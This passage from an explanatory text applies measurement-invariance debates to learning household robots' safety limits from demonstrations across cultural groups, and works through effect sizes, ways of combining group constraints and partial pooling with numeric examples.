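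Bratt reports that Welzel and colleagues also argue that averaging over a country solves the problem, because most errors are random. Averaging does work for random errors. If each of 1,000 people's answers has an error with a standard deviation of 1, their average is typically off by about 0.03. But a translation that raises everyone's answer by half a point also raises the average by half a point, however many people take part.

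A failed test matters more in some datasets than in others. Bratt compared plain country averages with adjusted scores for social and political trust, using 546,954 respondents from 39 European countries over 11 survey rounds, and found the two practically indistinguishable. In the study by Kusano and colleagues, plain averages and adjusted scores correlated at only 0.44. A researcher can compute both and see whether the conclusions change. If they don't, the failed test hardly matters for that comparison, although Bratt warns that plain averages can look more precise than they are.

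Passing a test isn't enough either. Bratt quotes two other critics, Robitzsch and Lüdtke, who write that invariance testing can't replace the non-statistical work of showing that measures are equivalent. The critics Funder and Gardiner worry that a ban on comparisons puts researchers who collect data in several countries at a disadvantage. The same could happen in robotics. If engineers had to pass a test before using recordings from several groups, the easiest way to comply would be to record only one group.

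### Setting a limit instead of comparing averages

Kusano and colleagues trace invariance testing to the selection of individual students and employees, where a biased test is unfair to the person who takes it. They argue that standards set for that purpose rarely suit comparisons between cultures. A household robot is more like the selection case, because its limit applies in each kitchen separately. A small error in a ranking of countries does little harm to the people who live in them, but a robot with the wrong limit may break a rule in somebody's home every day. Their argument therefore supports taking a failed test seriously here, although they made it to justify looser testing.

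They also argue that a difference in how one question works may be part of what researchers want to study, and that deleting the question to pass the test would lose it. The same argument applies to demonstrations. If an engineer removed the meat knife from the data, the kosher households and the careful ones would pass the test together, but the robot would have no rule about knives.

Critics also point out that some scales don't need a latent trait. Bratt's example is alcohol consumption, where researchers can add up units of beer and wine without expecting people who drink one to drink the other. The cost in the constrained decision problem is also a sum of this kind, so broken plates and burnt pans can both count towards it even if they are unrelated. If the constraint is a soft limit on total damage, the engineer can compare groups without estimating anyone's caution, as long as both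 groups had the same opportunities and count the same things as damage.

The defenders' standard has a gap of its own, since scalar invariance was designed for comparing averages. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, shows that it isn't enough for judging individuals. Let κ be the average trait in a person's group, ω the reliability of the total score (between 0 and 1), and C the person's score converted to the scale of the trait. The expected trait is then

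E(θ | C) = κ(1 − ω) + ωC

Suppose a household from a careful group (κ = 1) and one from a relaxed group (κ = −1) both score 0 after a week of recordings. If ω is 0.6, their expected caution is 0.4 and −0.4, even though their scores are the same and the groups have no DIF. Longer recordings make a household's group matter less. If they raise ω to 0.9, the expected caution becomes 0.1 and −0.1.

Neither side's main argument tells the engineer why a test failed. *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables* (2024) makes this complaint about the standard method, and *Don't let MI be misunderstood* recommends treating a failure as a finding and drawing a diagram of its possible causes. Suppose people leave a simmering pan 16% of the time in one country and 49% in another. In the first, 80% of the chances involve gas stoves, and in the second, 20% do. The other hobs switch themselves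 off. If people in both countries leave a pan on gas 5% of the time and a pan on an automatic hob 60% of the time, the stoves explain the whole gap:

0.8 · 5% + 0.2 · 60% = 16%

0.2 · 5% + 0.8 · 60% = 49%

The engineer can then use one constraint for everybody, which is stricter for gas stoves. She should look for a cause like this first, because it may leave no disagreement to resolve. But she has to include the stove in the model of the pan. According to *The mismeasure of comparability*, adjusting a total score for people's demographics doesn't repair a difference in a single item, and adjusting each household's total caution for its stove wouldn't either.

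### Measuring a failure by its consequences

A failed test gives little information about how large the differences are. *What to Do If Measurement Invariance Does Not Hold* (Lai, 2021) describes a review of 32 articles that compared men and women on a depression questionnaire. Each of the 20 questions had failed in at least one article, but only 31% of the studies reported enough to calculate the size of the differences.

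Lai recommends an effect size that compares the answers of people with the same trait. With Y for the answer, and R and F for the two groups, it is

d = (1 / SD) · √( ∫ (E_R(Y | θ) − E_F(Y | θ))² f_F(θ) dθ )

The formula squares the difference between the two groups' expected answers at each trait level θ and averages the result over the people in group F, whose traits have the distribution f_F. It then divides the square root of that average by the standard deviation of the answers. Among 11,663 American tenth-graders who answered five questions about their confidence in mathematics, d between boys and girls was about 0.1 for three of the questions and only 0.026 for the total score.

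Lai also calculates how differences between groups would affect decisions. If an employer picked the top 10% on a personality test with several non-invariant items, men would be chosen about 93% as often as women with the same traits. For the total score, Lai and colleagues set an equivalence margin, such as a tenth of a standard deviation, and accept the scores as equivalent only if the plausible differences stay within that margin at every relevant trait level.

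Total scores are a poor guide for a robot, though, because differences between items can cancel out. A robot that is too lenient with knives and too strict with stacks of plates has a small total error, but the kosher cook gets nothing in return for her knife rule from the smaller stacks. The engineer should therefore count the two kinds of error separately for each group g. The following measures are an adaptation:

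missed(g) = Σ w_g(s), over situations s that g forbids and the pooled limit permits

needless(g) = Σ w_g(s), over situations s that g allows and the pooled limit forbids

Here w_g(s) is how often situation s would come up in a week. The engineer can't take this number from the recordings. The kosher cook never cuts cheese with the meat knife, so the recorded frequency is zero, but a robot might do it daily to save time. The engineer has to simulate the robot with the pooled limit in kitchens like those of group g and count how often each situation comes up. For needless bans, she can also simulate the robot with the group's own limit and count the permitted shortcuts it takes there but not under the pooled limit.

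A difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter by these counts, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose each of two groups had 20,000 independent chances to leave a pan, and one left it 5.0% of the time and the other 5.6%. The difference is clearly significant (p ≈ 0.007). In a household with ten such chances a week, it amounts to about three extra crossings a year, which may not matter for an automatic hob. Now suppose the recordings include three kosher households, each with one chance to use the meat knife, and none of them uses it. Other households leave the knife alone 38% of the time, so the probability that three of them would all do so is 0.38³, or 5.5%. That isn't significant at the usual 5% level, but a robot with the pooled limit would break the kosher households' rule whenever the knife was handy.

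Saakyan and colleagues' 10.5% estimate also counts changed verdicts, so a bad joke has the same weight as advice to eat something poisonous. The engineer can instead weight each situation by the harm of a missed rule or the loss from a needless ban. She has to get these weights from a source other than the recordings.

### Combining the limits of two groups

If the difference is real and large enough to matter, the engineer has to choose what the robot will do. In the earlier example of the room with four equally short routes, A and B now stand for groups. Group A forbids cells 1 and 2, and group B forbids cells 2 and 3.

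| Response | Forbidden cells | Cost to A | Cost to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate limit for each group | 1 and 2 for A, 2 and 3 for B | None | None |
| Everything anyone forbids | 1, 2 and 3 | Can't use cell 3 | Can't use cell 1 |
| Only what all forbid | 2 | Robot enters cell 1 | Robot enters cell 3 |
| Majority vote, if A is larger | 1 and 2 | None | Robot enters cell 3 and can't use cell 1 |

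Separate limits require more data, which the table doesn't show. The engineer can reduce the amount needed by using all the recordings to learn about cell 2 and separating only cells 1 and 3. The robot also has to know whose kitchen it is in. If it guesses the group and is wrong in one household out of ten, it will use the wrong limit in that household every day until someone corrects it. When a member of A shares a kitchen with a member of B, there is no separate limit to apply.

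Forbidding everything that any group forbids enforces every rule. With only groups A and B, this leaves the route through cell 4 open, but if a third group forbids cell 4, no route remains and the constrained decision problem has no solution. This becomes likely as groups are added. Suppose each group has a 10% chance of forbidding any given cell, independently of the others. The chance that all four routes are closed is then about 18% with ten groups and 84% with thirty. The robot could stand still instead, but that may also break a rule. If one household forbids touching another person's pan and another forbids leaving any pan unattended on a lit stove, a robot alone with someone's pan on a lit stove can't obey both.

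If the robot avoids only what every group forbids, it has more actions available but can break rules that only some groups hold. Fitting a single hard constraint to pooled demonstrations produces exactly this behavior, so an engineer who pools them despite a failed test unintentionally chooses it.

A vote prevents one group from deciding for all the others, but a minority such as the kosher households will lose every vote about its own rules. Voting on each cell separately can also produce a set of constraints that no group holds. For example, a room might have only three routes across, one through each of cells 1, 2 and 3. If group A forbids cells 1 and 2, B forbids 2 and 3, and C forbids 1 and 3, each group leaves one route open. But two of the three groups forbid each cell, so if the groups are equal in size, they would vote to forbid all three cells.

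These last three responses are special cases of one rule. Let p be the probability that a household forbids an action, h the harm if the robot breaks the household's rule, and ℓ the loss if it obeys a rule the household doesn't have. Permitting the action costs p · h on average and forbidding it costs (1 − p) · ℓ, so forbidding is better when

p > ℓ / (h + ℓ)

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and the rule is a majority vote. If breaking a rule is vastly worse, the threshold approaches zero and the robot forbids everything that anyone forbids. If needless bans are vastly worse, it forbids only what everyone forbids. If breaking a rule is 20 times as bad as a needless ban, the threshold is 4.8%. The robot should then avoid cutting cheese with the meat knife in the country where 10% of households keep kosher, but not in the country where 4% do, even though a kosher household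 would mind just as much in either country.

The robot can also start with one response and switch to another. In a new home, it could at first avoid everything that anyone forbids, provided this leaves it something to do, and then drop the rules that the household says it doesn't have. The needless bans would then last only a few days. This works only if people answer questions about their rules correctly, and some will probably find the questions annoying.

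### Drawing small groups toward the average

A hierarchical model is a compromise between separate limits and one pooled limit. It assumes that the groups' limits differ but are spread around a common average. For one kind of situation, let y_g be the average limit measured in group g, n_g the number of households, and μ the average over all groups. The estimate for the group is

L_g = w_g · y_g + (1 − w_g) · μ, with w_g = τ² / (τ² + σ² / n_g)

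Here τ² is the variance of the true limits between groups, and σ² is the variance of measured limits between households in the same group. The weight w_g is near 1 for a large group, so its estimate stays close to its own average, and lower for a small group, because a few households can easily be atypical. Statisticians call this partial pooling. Sočan relates the formula for individuals to an older one by Kelley, which moves a person's score toward the group average in the same way when the test is unreliable.

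For example, suppose the limit on using the meat knife near cheese, measured in minutes saved as before, has an overall average of 3 minutes, with τ = 2 and σ = 6.

| Group | Households | Own average | Weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosher, few recordings | 4 | 13 minutes | 0.31 | 6.1 minutes |
| Kosher, many recordings | 36 | 13 minutes | 0.80 | 11.0 minutes |
| Relaxed, few recordings | 4 | 1 minute | 0.31 | 2.4 minutes |

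Pulling the estimates toward the average is harmless for the relaxed households and may well correct a chance result. It is a serious mistake for the four kosher households, because a robot with this estimate would use the meat knife whenever that saved seven minutes, which the cook would never do. Partial pooling usually reduces the average error over all groups, but it does this by treating a group's unusual results as probably due to chance, and small groups with unusual rules most need protection.

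The bell curve is part of the problem, because most households have no special rule about the knife and a few have a very strict one, so the true limits form two clusters instead of one. The engineer in the example could notice this, because under the model fewer than 1% of groups of four households would have an average as far from 3 minutes as 13 minutes is. She could then use a mixture of two classes, or a distribution that allows a few large differences. With only a handful of groups, the data won't show which distribution is right.

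With just two groups, she can't reliably estimate τ² either, because she has only one difference between groups to estimate it from. She has to set the weight by judgment or find more groups. If A's penalty for entering cell 1 is 10 units of reward and B's is zero, the average is 5. Giving each group's own penalty a weight of 0.6 and the average a weight of 0.4 produces estimates of 8 for A and 2 for B. The robot would then enter cell 1 in A's home for a gain of 9, which A forbids, and would pass up a gain of 1 in B's home, which B would take. Nothing changes for cell 2, where both penalties are 10.

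The pull toward the average also keeps the estimate finite for a group that refrains on every recorded occasion. If people describe a rule as absolute, the engineer should still enforce it separately as a hard constraint.

### Choices that no test can make

A test can estimate how often each limit would fail each group, but not how bad a failure would be. The ratio of h to ℓ determines whether the robot respects a rule that 4% of households hold, and recordings can't establish what that ratio should be. An engineer can ask the kosher cook how much she would mind the rule being broken, and her neighbours how much they would mind the extra washing up, but the engineer still has to decide how to weigh their answers.

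The same is true of fairness between groups. Suppose one limit would lead to no broken rules a year in A's homes and ten in B's, while another would lead to six in each. If both groups have the same number of households, the first limit leads to fewer broken rules in total, but the second is better for the group that does worse. People who agree on all the numbers can reasonably disagree about which limit to choose.

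The engineer also has to decide whose limits count. For a rule that mainly concerns the household, such as the one about the meat knife, there is a good case for following the residents' limits. An unattended gas stove is different because a fire can spread to the flat next door. A household that is relaxed about it is accepting a risk on behalf of neighbours who don't appear in the recordings.
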